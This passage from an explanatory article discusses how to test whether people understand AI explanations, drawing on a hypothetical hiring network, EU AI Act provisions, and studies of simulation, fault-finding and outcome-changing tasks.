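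A person's row also depends on her purpose. If the applicant wants to contest her rejection instead of applying again, she has to assess whether the network relied on something it should not have used. Advice about certificates will not help her do that.

The passing score should be hard to reach by luck. The auditor, for example, must identify all eight versions correctly, and guessing would achieve that only once in 256 attempts. The manager needs two limits because she could catch every wrong score by flagging all 40 applications. How strict each limit should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Overlooking a good applicant may be worse than spending ten minutes checking a score that turns out to be right.

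When a requirement covers a whole group, the company also has to decide how many people must pass, and test enough of them. If 40 of 50 applicants tested pass, the pass rate in that sample is 80%, but the rate among all applicants could plausibly be from about 67% to 89%. The company should also test some people without the explanation. If managers flag eight of the ten wrong scores with or without it, they understand enough for the purpose, but the explanation made no measurable difference.

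The choice of applicants to test also matters. Langer and colleagues cite a study by Kizilcec in which an explanation affected how fair people found a decision only when the outcome was not what they had expected. Perceived fairness differs from understanding, but people who get the outcome they expected may also read an explanation less carefully. Testing successful applicants could therefore reveal little about how well rejected applicants understand an explanation.

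To fill in the purposes, the company has to ask people. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) describes several ways to do this, many borrowed from software development, where collecting users' needs is a familiar problem. Some researchers think data scientists may struggle to discuss explanation methods directly with the people concerned, and advise asking them what they want to achieve. Others treat an explanation as the answer to a question, and offer people a list of questions to choose from. For example, a manager can say she wants to know when to ignore the score, even if she has never heard of feature attribution.

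Hashemi and colleagues use a review of earlier research to propose a mapping that recommends a method based on the type of user and the properties those users want in an explanation. Such a mapping can shorten the list of candidate methods, but it leaves out the ability, the task and the score, so a company can't use it to find out whether the recommended method worked for its own managers.

### Describing people by role or by knowledge and goals

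Langer and colleagues sort stakeholders into five roles: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. Deployers decide where to use a system, and regulators set the rules and monitor everyone else. In the hiring example, the manager is a user, the applicant is an affected party, and the auditor fits best among the regulators. A list of roles helps a company notice whom it has forgotten. The table above, for example, has no row for the personnel director who bought the network and is responsible for using it lawfully. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that one person can have several roles, and that novice and expert developers may want different things.

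Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, argue that classifying people by role hides important differences between them. In one earlier classification, doctors and patients could both count as "consumers" of a diagnostic model, although they probably need different explanations because their medical knowledge differs. Ranking people from novice to expert does not solve the problem, because it ignores what they know from experience. Suresh and colleagues therefore describe what a person knows separately from what she wants to do.

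They distinguish three types of knowledge. Formal knowledge comes from prolonged study, instrumental knowledge from using tools, and personal knowledge from a person's own life and work. Each type can concern machine learning, the field the data comes from, or the wider social setting, which makes nine combinations. A nurse who was rejected after parental leave may know nothing about machine learning but a good deal about how employers treat career breaks. A statistician with the same score could probably read a table of the network's errors but might not see why the gap matters.

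Suresh and colleagues describe what people want on three levels. The top level has two long-term goals, understanding the model and building trust in it. The middle level has seven objectives, such as improving a model, justifying a decision or contesting it. The bottom level has five tasks, such as assessing whether a prediction is reliable or detecting discriminatory behaviour. These tasks are closer to abilities than to the concrete exercises in the table above. The same task can serve several objectives. Detecting discrimination can help an applicant contest her rejection, an auditor check whether the company complies with the law, and a developer improve the network. People in different roles can also share an objective. Lawyers and activists may want to contest decisions too, and people without technical training sometimes notice errors that developers miss.

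This way of describing people is especially useful for recruiting participants. Suresh and colleagues suggest that medical students may be able to replace doctors who are too busy for a study, because the students share the relevant formal knowledge. But a study of explanations for loan decisions may be misleading if its participants lack the personal knowledge that real applicants have. By the same reasoning, trainee recruiters might be able to stand in for the hiring manager, but students who have never had a career break would be doubtful substitutes for the nurse. The company could check whether the trainees are suitable by giving a few real managers the same test and comparing the scores.

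Suresh and colleagues evaluated their framework by using it to classify 58 papers, each read by at least two of them. Every category appeared in more than one paper, but a few aims did not fit, such as persuading the user, which they left out because the company imposes it on the user. The classification is reasonable evidence that the framework covers the existing literature. It does not show that the framework helps researchers design better tests, which would require comparing researchers who use it with researchers who don't.

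The classification also shows that researchers have neglected people who want to contest a decision or understand how their own data is used. Only seven of the 58 papers covered the first goal and six the second, while improving a model and justifying a decision were each covered in 21. The papers on the two neglected goals mostly made a legal case for them and did not develop methods.

People's knowledge and goals are more useful than their roles for writing a test, because they determine which ability matters and who can take part. The company still needs roles to work out its legal duties, since the law gives affected people rights regardless of what they know.

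### What European law requires

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates count as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers, the companies that develop such systems or have them developed, to make the systems transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that those organisations can understand.

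Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system, such as the hiring manager. The provider must enable them, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to "properly understand" the system's relevant capacities and limitations. They must also be able to detect anomalies, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly and overrule it.

Article 86 gives the applicant the right to demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements from the company that rejected her. The right applies if the decision was based on a high-risk system and has legal or similarly significant effects on her, and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights.

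The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It left the wording of these three articles unchanged but postponed Articles 13 and 14. They will apply to hiring systems from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

The amendment did not postpone Article 86, which applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. It is less clear whether an applicant can already use it, because the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying hiring systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems already in use when those rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A private company that installed its hiring network in 2026 and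 never redesigned it might therefore never have to comply with any of the three articles.

The amendment also weakened Article 4, a broader duty that had required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Organisations now only have to take measures to help staff develop this knowledge, because legislators concluded that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones. A company can probably meet the new duty by offering a course, whether or not staff learn from it.

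The General Data Protection Regulation's duty to provide meaningful information applies to decisions made solely by automated means that significantly affect a person. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this duty in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

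None of these provisions specifies how to test understanding. They identify who must understand the system and, roughly, which aspect of it and for what purpose. Article 14 goes furthest, because one can observe whether a manager detects anomalies and overrules the system, but it sets no task or passing score. The provisions for applicants mostly describe the information rather than what the reader must be able to do with it. A judge can decide whether a letter is clear by reading it, but judges are unusually practised readers, so what is clear to them may not be clear to most applicants.

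The European Union's AI Act requires the Commission to request technical standards for high-risk systems and to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. The standards are late, which is one reason for the postponement. Either the standards or the guidelines could describe a test of understanding for people who oversee AI systems, but the Act does not require this.

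## Testing whether people can predict what the system will do

Researchers often test understanding by asking people to predict a system's outputs, partly because the tests are easy to mark. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) worked out detailed procedures for both forward and counterfactual simulation tests, and later researchers have often copied or tried to repair their design. In both procedures, people predict outputs once without explanations and once with them. Researchers attribute any improvement to the explanation method.

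### Forward simulation

Suppose the hiring company wants to know whether bar charts of feature attributions help its managers predict which applicants the network will score 70 or higher. A forward test in Hase and Bansal's style has six steps.

1. Choose 16 application forms for learning and 32 different forms for testing. On half of the test forms the network should have been right, in the judgement of experienced recruiters, and on half it should have been wrong. Within each half, it should have put equal numbers of applicants above and below the cut-off.
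2. Show a manager the 16 learning forms with the network's output and the recruiters' verdict on each, but no charts.
3. Take the learning forms away. Ask her to predict the output for all 32 test forms. Do not let her skip any, and do not tell her which predictions were right.
4. Give her the 16 learning forms again, this time with a bar chart beside each.
5. Take the forms and charts away, and ask her to predict the outputs for the same 32 test forms again.
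6. Subtract her first accuracy from her second:

gain = accuracy after − accuracy before

If she gets 20 of the 32 right before seeing the charts (62.5%) and 24 right afterwards (75%), her gain is 12.5 percentage points.

One manager's gain is weak evidence, because a difference of 12.5 points between two rounds may be luck. Someone who would get 70% right in the long run can easily score anywhere between about 54% and 86% on 32 forms. Researchers therefore average the gains of many people to measure how much the charts help. A company that wants to know whether a particular manager understands the network should look at her final score, preferably on far more than 32 forms.

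### Counterfactual simulation

The counterfactual test has no learning phase.

1. Choose 32 forms and make an altered version of each by changing one to three entries at random. Select the alterations so that the network's output changes for about half of the forms and stays the same for the rest.
2. Show the manager an original form, the recruiters' verdict, the network's output and the altered form. Ask her to predict the output for the altered form, and go through all 32 in this way.
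3. Go through the same 32 pairs again, adding a bar chart that explains the network's output for the original form.
4. Subtract her first accuracy from her second.

In the forward test, the manager has to draw general lessons from 16 explained cases, remember them and apply them to people she hasn't seen before. In the counterfactual test, she has the explanation in front of her and only needs to apply it to a slightly different form. The forward test is therefore closer to measuring how well she understands the system, while the counterfactual test is closer to measuring how well she understands a single output.

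Hase and Bansal chose this variant over Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version, in which people name the change themselves, because predictions are easier to collect in large numbers. Later papers have adapted the test to language models, including *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026).

### Hase and Bansal's experiment

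Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, since some of the explanations involved probabilities. They tested the students in person and dropped two who failed a check on the procedure and one who finished suspiciously fast. Ten students took a second test with a different dataset and explanation method, bringing the total to 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

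The students predicted the outputs of neural networks. On the text task, the network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and it was right about 81% of the time. On the tabular task, it used a row of facts about a person to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year, and it was right about 83% of the time.

In each test, a student saw explanations from one of five methods. Two of them, LIME and Anchors, already existed. The prototype method showed the most similar known case and the features that made it similar. The decision boundary method showed a short series of edits that would lead to the opposite output, with the network's score after each edit. The composite method combined the other four. The prototype method comes with its own classifier, so students in that group were predicting the output of a slightly different network than the other students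 were.

Within each task, all students saw the same set of items in both rounds, so no student's score could rise because the second round had easier items. This design also made the evidence less varied and the margins of error wider.

### Four controls

Hase and Bansal describe their tests as the first to combine four controls. If any one is missing, people can score well for reasons that have little to do with understanding.

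They kept the explained examples separate from the test items, whereas three earlier studies had used the same items for both. LIME's output includes an estimate of the network's probability, so anyone who sees it next to a test item can usually read off the answer. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical explanation that encodes only the classifier's output. Participants who saw it during the test would score 100% without learning anything about the classifier. The counterfactual test does show explanations while people answer, but those explanations are for the original input, and the question is about the altered one.

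Hase and Bansal also measured a baseline by testing students before they saw any explanations. On the tabular task, students correctly predicted about 71% of the outputs at baseline, and those who then saw composite explanations improved by a third of a percentage point. If Hase and Bansal had tested them only at the end, they would have found accuracy of roughly 71%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, and might have concluded that the explanations worked.

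The third control, balancing, prevents people from scoring well by ignoring the classifier and answering the underlying question themselves. Suppose a classifier judges whether 100 film reviews are positive or negative and is right about 80 of them. A participant who judges every review correctly will match the classifier on those 80 and differ on the other 20, so she scores 80% at predicting a classifier she knows nothing about. If the test instead contains 50 reviews that the classifier got right and 50 that it got wrong, the same strategy scores 50%, which is chance. Hase and Bansal also balanced positive and negative outputs, so a participant who always answered "positive" would have scored 50% too.

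A balanced test contains far more mistakes than people meet in practice, so scores on it can differ from how accurately people predict the system at work. A manager who predicts 90% of the network's right outputs and 30% of its wrong ones scores 60% on a balanced test. If the network is right about 80% of ordinary applicants, she would predict 78% of its outputs at work (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30). Researchers can avoid confusion by reporting accuracy on right and wrong outputs separately. Those figures would also be more useful to the company, since the manager's job is to notice the wrong outputs.

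Finally, students had to make a prediction for every item. This matters most for methods such as Anchors, whose rules apply only to some inputs, because letting people skip items can make a rule that covers few of them look excellent. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on such rules, points out that longer, more specific rules cover fewer cases. Suppose a rule covers 10 of 100 applicants, and managers who know it predict 9 of those 10 correctly. If they may skip the other 90, they score 90%. If they have to answer and can only guess, they get about 45 of the 90 right and score about 54% overall.

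### What the explanations achieved

The table shows the average gain for each method in percentage points, with the margin of error at 95% confidence. The first two columns combine forward and counterfactual tests. The last two group the same responses by test and combine text and tabular data.

| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 ± 9.58 | **11.25 ± 8.83** | 5.70 ± 9.05 | 5.25 ± 10.59 |
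| Anchors | 1.71 ± 9.43 | 5.01 ± 8.58 | 0.86 ± 10.48 | 5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototypes | 3.68 ± 9.67 | 1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | 5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | 2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | 3.80 ± 11.09 | 0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | 7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only the two gains in bold were distinguishable from zero. LIME raised accuracy on tabular data by 11.25 points, and prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.53 points. However, the true gain for LIME could plausibly be as small as two or three points, and neither gain would still be distinguishable from zero after a strict correction for making twenty comparisons.

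The other eighteen figures do not show that the methods failed, because with margins of error of around ten points, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of five. It does make large and general benefits unlikely, and it gives no sign that the benefits of different explanations add up when they are combined.

Individual items suggest what went wrong. The network classified one review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers". LIME gave positive weight to "funny" and "moment", which had not changed, so a student could work out that the output would probably stay the same. Among students who saw LIME or prototypes, three of six predictions were right beforehand and five of six afterwards.

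Another positive review began "A bittersweet film", and the altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes. The Anchors explanation was a rule that if the review contains "bittersweet", the output is positive. The rule may well have been true, but it no longer applied once the word was gone, and people can't predict what happens without the word just from knowing that the word is sufficient for a positive output. The output changed to negative, and only 7 of 13 students predicted this after seeing explanations.

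### Practice or explanation

An improvement between the two rounds of the forward test need not come from the explanations, although Hase and Bansal write that it must. By the second round, a student has studied the same 16 examples twice and is seeing the same test items again. She may do better because she has spotted a pattern she missed before or has had longer to think. She may also be tired, which would hide a real benefit. Colin and colleagues criticise the fixed order of the rounds, arguing that such learning effects can heavily bias the results.

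Practice effects can be large. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people who never saw an explanation still reduced their average error by 11.3% between the practice and testing phases. The reduction was 14.5% for people who received useful explanations and 9.3% for people who received placebo explanations. Someone who looked only at the group with useful explanations would have credited the explanations with the full 14.5%, although most of that improvement would probably have happened without them.

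Hase and Bansal's figures give some idea of how much practice affected their results. In the forward test, accuracy fell slightly with three of the five methods, so practice cannot have helped much unless the explanations were confusing. In the counterfactual test, accuracy rose with all five. The four methods other than prototypes gained 5.4 points on average, weighted by the number of responses. This pattern could mean that all five methods were mildly useful, but practice could also produce it, and prototypes did only about four points better than the rest. Practice is a less likely explanation for the LIME result, because the other four methods gained only 2.9 points on average on tabular data. Comparing the methods with each other is fairer than comparing each method's gain with zero, because students in every group had the same amount of practice.

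A control group would show how much of the improvement comes from the charts. The company could randomly assign some managers to go through every step of the forward test, including the second look at the learning forms, without receiving any charts. If managers with charts gain 11 points and managers without them gain 6, the charts are responsible for about 5. In the counterfactual test, the control group would answer the same 32 questions twice. A third group could receive charts for other applicants' forms, to test whether people concentrate harder whenever they have something extra to look at.

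This requires many more people. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that 50 people per group would give them an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 points. Hase and Bansal had about four tests for each combination of method and dataset.

### Image classifiers and the utility score

Colin and colleagues avoided order effects by giving each participant only one condition. They recruited 1,150 people online to predict the outputs of image classifiers, and 723 passed their checks. The explanations were heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Six groups each saw heatmaps from a different attribution method, and a seventh saw none. An eighth group saw a map of what stands out visually in the image, computed without using the classifier, so it could not explain the classifier.

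Three times, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images without heatmaps. They could look back at the studied images during the tests, because some of Hase and Bansal's students had complained that they could not remember what they had learned. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) addressed the same complaint by alternating learning and test items, but still found no definite gain in prediction over a group without explanations.

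Colin and colleagues report a ratio instead of a difference:

utility after K examples = accuracy of people who studied K examples with explanations ÷ accuracy of people who studied the same K examples without them

A utility of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. An overall utility score combines the values from the three rounds.

The results varied greatly between tasks. In the first, the classifier was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow. After three rounds, people who had seen heatmaps from a method called Grad-CAM predicted 84.1% of its outputs, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen none, which is a utility of 1.34. Two other methods also helped significantly. In the second task, which involved leaves from two plant families, three methods other than Grad-CAM helped, with overall utilities of 1.11 to 1.13. In the third,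 no method helped participants predict when a classifier would confuse kit foxes with red foxes, and overall utilities ranged from 0.90 to 1.00.

Utilities from different tasks are hard to compare, because the highest possible value depends on how well people do without help. By the final round, people without heatmaps correctly predicted 78.6% of the outputs for leaves, so perfect accuracy with heatmaps would have given a utility of only 1.27. For huskies and wolves, the maximum was 1.59. Part of the difference between 1.34 and 1.13 may therefore come from how well people did without heatmaps, so it is safer to report both accuracies along with the ratio.

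Colin and colleagues also suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but their evidence is mixed. For the dogs and the foxes, people who saw the irrelevant maps did worse than people who saw no maps, with utilities of 0.95 and 0.94. For the leaves, they did slightly better, with a utility of 1.02.

Their explanation of the fox result is more persuasive. A heatmap shows which parts of an image affected the classification, but not which features of those parts mattered. People can guess the rule if snow is highlighted behind every animal that the classifier labels a wolf. But when an ear is highlighted on both kinds of fox, they still don't know whether its shape, size or colour made the difference. Across the tasks, heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Heatmaps that scored higher on a common computed measure of faithfulness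 were not more useful, and if anything were slightly less so.

### Following an explanation and learning from it

If the explanation contains the whole rule and stays on the screen, participants only have to apply the rule, so a simulation test instead measures how easy the explanation is to use. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, used this kind of test to find out which features of a rule set slow people down.

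The participants read rules that supposedly determined which foods or medicines a computer would recommend to aliens. Because the recommendations were for aliens, prior knowledge could not help. Participants answered three kinds of question: choosing a recommendation that fitted the rules, checking whether a given recommendation fitted, and judging whether a change in the alien's circumstances would change whether a recommendation fitted.

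In Lage and colleagues' experiments, new concepts slowed people down most. A rule set for hiring, for example, might define "settled applicant" as someone with a degree and no gap over a year, then use that phrase in later rules. Each extra concept added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly. Each extra line added about one second and each extra term in a rule's output about two, although these two effects were statistically clear in only one of the two settings. Repeating the same condition in several rules made no significant difference.

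More surprisingly, people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept in full each time than when the rules defined it once and then referred to it by name, as programmers and lawyers usually do. Lage and colleagues suspect that definitions make rules harder to scan, and that highlighting might solve the problem.

Questions about a change took 9 to 21 seconds longer on average than questions that asked for a recommendation, and people got more of them wrong. None of the features of the rules significantly affected accuracy. This may be because Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people spent longer on difficult rules instead of making more mistakes. The researchers had also excluded many people who might have struggled. Of 900 recruits, 367 remained after they removed those who failed the practice questions and a few who took over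 five minutes on one question.

Even a model that people can read in full may take too long to follow by hand. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports an experiment in which people took longer the more operations they had to carry out, and some needed over half an hour to work through a neural network. A manager with two minutes for each application would not have time to do this.

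In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 participants to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. The researchers called the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. For some participants, the explanation was a decision tree that imitated the network. For others, it was a list of weights to multiply the inputs by before adding them up. The researchers tested the same people with and without the explanation on screen, which shows how much of it they had retained.

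With the tree on the screen, people correctly predicted 78.7% of the outputs for mushrooms and 74.8% for wines. Without it, they predicted 63.9% for both, because they could not remember the whole tree. People who had learned from weights did about equally well with and without them, which Bin Rawshan and colleagues interpret as evidence that weights are easier to memorise.

Which format was better depended on the data. When the explanation was hidden, people who had learned the weights did better on wines (72.3% to 63.9%). When it was visible, people with the tree did better on mushrooms (78.7% to 65.6%). The researchers point out that the inputs combine in a fairly simple additive way for wines but not for mushrooms. Earlier studies that found one format or the other better may therefore both have been right about their own data.

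Participants also had to change the network's output by changing one input, which is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's original counterfactual task. On wines, people with weights succeeded 43.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% for people with the tree. People with the tree tended to make smaller changes, perhaps because they aimed just beyond a threshold they remembered. The tree's thresholds did not quite match the network's.

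Every group received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether either format was better than seeing examples alone. Participants could have learned a good deal from the feedback they received after each of the 40 predictions. Another 300 people failed the comprehension check at the start, so the results describe only the slightly more than half of recruits who could read the explanations. A company that gives such explanations to every rejected applicant should expect weaker results.

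### Recent tests with inaccurate and accurate explanations

In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 participants estimated home prices with the help of a model, as in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments with apartments. A control group received no explanations, while the other three groups received feature attributions, ordinary counterfactual explanations, or counterfactuals that gave a range of values instead of a single one. After a series of examples, the researchers hid the predictions and explanations and asked everyone to predict the model's prices. The four groups did not differ significantly on this task.

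The paper still concludes that ranges improve understanding of the model, because people who saw ranges in an earlier phase made better estimates of the true price. But those people could see the model's prediction while estimating, and may have done better by relying on it more. Results from the only phase in which people had to predict the model's output don't support the conclusion, although that output was a price, which is harder to predict exactly than one of two classes.

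Poor explanations are one possible reason for such null results. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) examined image classifiers that explain an output by showing how much each part of an object, such as a bird's wing, contributed to it. When the researchers painted over a part with a flat colour, existing classifiers still assigned it 75% to 95% of its original contribution. People who learned from such explanations would watch the wrong part of the image.

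Baer and colleagues tested directly whether accuracy of this kind matters to people. They generated wavy curves and hid a peak or a dip in each. A simulated classifier labeled a curve "Class A" if it contained the peak and "Class B" if it contained the dip. A heatmap over each curve highlighted where to look. For one group, the highlighted area fully covered the hidden feature. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted it to cover 85%, 70% or 55% of the feature. After 20 practice curves with feedback, each of the 200 participants predicted the class of 20 more.

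The heatmap stayed on the screen during the test, which Hase and Bansal's first control would normally rule out. This was not a problem here, because the heatmap showed only where the feature was, and participants still had to work out what was there and what it meant.

| Overlap between heatmap and hidden feature | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

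Guessing would have given 50% accuracy. Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but the drop between 100% and 85% overlap could have been chance. Reducing the overlap from 70% to 55% had little further effect, because hardly anyone was learning from the heatmap by then. No group went without heatmaps, so it is unclear whether the bad ones misled people or were merely useless.

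Few participants scored near the 69.0% average. Of the 51 with perfect heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 80% of the outputs correctly, while many of the others scored close to chance. An explanation that works very well for some people and not at all for others can produce the same average as one that helps everybody a little. The company needs to know how many of its managers would pass, so researchers should report the spread of scores as well as the mean.

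Baer and colleagues also asked participants what pattern the classifier used. Of the 23 who predicted well with perfect heatmaps, 12 described the peaks and dips. Nine named something else, such as the general trend of the curve, and two said they had found no pattern or described only the heatmap. Some of these 11 may have known more than they could put into words, since curves are hard to describe. Others may have learned to link a shape under the coloured area with a class without understanding what the classifier was doing. Participants of either kind could predict well, so we can't use their prediction scores to tell which of them understood the classifier.

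## Testing whether people can find faults, change outcomes and explain

A hiring manager may predict a network's outputs well but overlook its mistakes, and an applicant may know how to raise her score without being able to predict it. Researchers who want to measure these abilities therefore have to test them separately from prediction. These tests take more work to mark than prediction tests, because researchers can't get the answers by running the network. They have to know where a fault lies, decide which changes to an applicant's form are allowed, or judge a written explanation.

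### Finding faults

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and used it to examine a classifier that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was right about 94% of the messages kept back for testing, but LIME's bar charts showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test messages came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem.

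The review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) outlines three tests by Ribeiro and colleagues. In the first, people looked at explanations from two classifiers and chose the one they thought would work better on new data. The score is the share of people who choose correctly, and guessing gives 50%. In the second, people tried to improve a faulty classifier, trained on discussion groups, by changing which inputs it used. A researcher can score this by how accurate the classifier becomes on new text. In the third, people said how far they trusted a classifier before and after seeing explanations that might reveal an undesirable correlation. Ribeiro and colleagues report that people without expertise in machine learning could pick the better classifier and greatly improve the faulty one.

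The type of fault probably made this easier. Anyone who sees "Posting" near the top of a chart about religion knows that something is wrong. A manager would notice just as quickly if the hiring network relied on the applicant's reference number. But she might see nothing odd in a chart showing the employment gap, even if the gap mattered only as a proxy for parental leave.

People can also do well on the improvement test by using ordinary knowledge. Someone could improve the religion classifier by removing every word that doesn't sound religious, without learning anything about how it works. To rule this out, researchers need a control group that sees the words but not their weights.

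Developers often don't know what kind of flaw to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation by planting flaws. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so that a model would learn to use the addition as a shortcut. To check that it had, they took images without the addition that the model had put in other classes, inserted the addition, and calculated:

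shortcut score = images that switch to the linked class ÷ all images tested

They counted a model as flawed if its shortcut score was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1. The hiring company could do the same by training a copy of its network on forms in which every successful applicant has a certain agency code. If adding the code to 100 forms with scores below 70 raises 90 of them to 70 or more, the copy's shortcut score is 0.9.

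Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge classifiers of dog breeds. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for use, and gave their reasons. The study compared a control condition, which showed only the model's predictions, with three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, rankings of the training images that had most influenced an output, and scores for how much the model relied on concepts that people had named, such as stripes.

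Researchers told one group of participants that the models might rely on such shortcuts and told the other group nothing. None of the explanations helped the second group. In the first group, only the concept scores helped, and only when the flaw was visible, which the blur was not. Concept scores are of little use against a flaw that nobody suspects, because somebody has to name a concept before the method can test for it.

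As with the auditor's test, ratings of flawed models mean little without ratings of normal ones, because a cautious person may give every model a 2. Researchers also need normal models to count false alarms. In a separate analysis without participants, Adebayo and colleagues found that feature attributions sometimes pointed to a shortcut that the model did not use.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes their pessimistic conclusion. It proposes another way to score explanation methods and argues that some methods may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts. But its scores evaluate only the methods, and people may overlook a clue in an explanation.

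People may also see the clue and misjudge it. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants rated an AI system by which features of a scene it had represented. If the system had the relevant features right, their ratings didn't depend on whether it also relied on the irrelevant background. If it had the relevant features wrong, they rated it more highly for getting the background right, even though relying on the background instead of the relevant features is a shortcut. An explanation can therefore show a fault accurately and still make the system look better.

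Something similar can happen when people look for individual wrong outputs. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the more an explanation convinced people that a language model's answer was right, the worse they were at detecting wrong answers.

At the other extreme, a fault can be so easy to see that finding it takes hardly any understanding. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that shows how fairly an algorithm suggests vacancies to different groups of job seekers. The researchers used artificial candidates and planted disadvantages, for example by giving women and people over 53 fewer skills on average, so they knew which groups the dashboard should flag. Thirty-five human resources employees and 35 job seekers each chose an attribute, such as age or gender, and named the group that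 experienced the most bias.

Of the 70 participants, 42 (60%) named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women". Leaving those answers out would raise the success rate to 75%, so researchers should decide how to treat them before seeing the data. People who spent longer on the task were more likely to succeed, but those who had scored higher on a test of how the dashboard works were not. Verheyden and colleagues think this is because the dashboard shows at a glance which groups have the worst scores.

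### Changing outcomes

An applicant who wants an interview mainly needs to be able to change her score. Arora and colleagues tested this ability in 173 people online, using two models that judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People can tell the difference only about 60% of the time, while both models were right almost 90% of the time, so participants could not do well just by judging the reviews themselves.

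For each review, participants first guessed the model's output. They then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the model's confidence in its output or, ideally, switch the output to the opposite one. After each edit, they saw the new output and confidence. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", but could not alter the guest's experience, for example by adding that the staff were unfriendly. In the 20 training reviews, some groups also saw highlights on the words that an explanation method identified as important. The 10 test reviews had no highlights. Arora and colleagues measured the share of reviews for which participants switched the output and the average fall in the model's confidence.

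The simpler of the two models was linear, meaning it gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. People who could see the weights flipped 36.7% of the training reviews, while people who couldn't flipped 8.2%. In the test reviews, the difference almost disappeared (16.0% to 15.0%). People who had seen the weights still lowered the model's confidence by about three points more than the others. The paper's text describes this difference as statistically significant, but the 95% margin of error just includes zero.

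Seeing the weights did not clearly improve prediction either, even though researchers often regard linear models as understandable in themselves and people here could also try out their own changes. People who saw the weights guessed 54.5% of the outputs correctly, compared with 53.1% for people who did not, and chance is about 50%.

The other model was a neural network called BERT. The table shows how people did with different explanations. Integrated gradients is an attribution method. The "imitation model" is a linear model that Arora and colleagues trained to copy BERT's outputs. It matched them on 88.2% of a large set of other reviews. The cue words are the 20 words that the imitation model linked most strongly with each class.

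| Explanation during training | Outputs guessed correctly | Test reviews flipped | Fall in confidence on test reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Word weights from the imitation model | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| Word weights and cue words from the imitation model | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

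Only the combination of weights and cue words clearly improved editing on the test reviews, and nothing clearly improved prediction. People given cue words flipped the model's output on more than twice as many reviews as people without explanations, but were no better at guessing the output, so a study that measured only prediction would have missed what they had learned. Arora and colleagues suggest that people need to know how the many factors combine to predict an output, but need only a few associations to push it in one direction.

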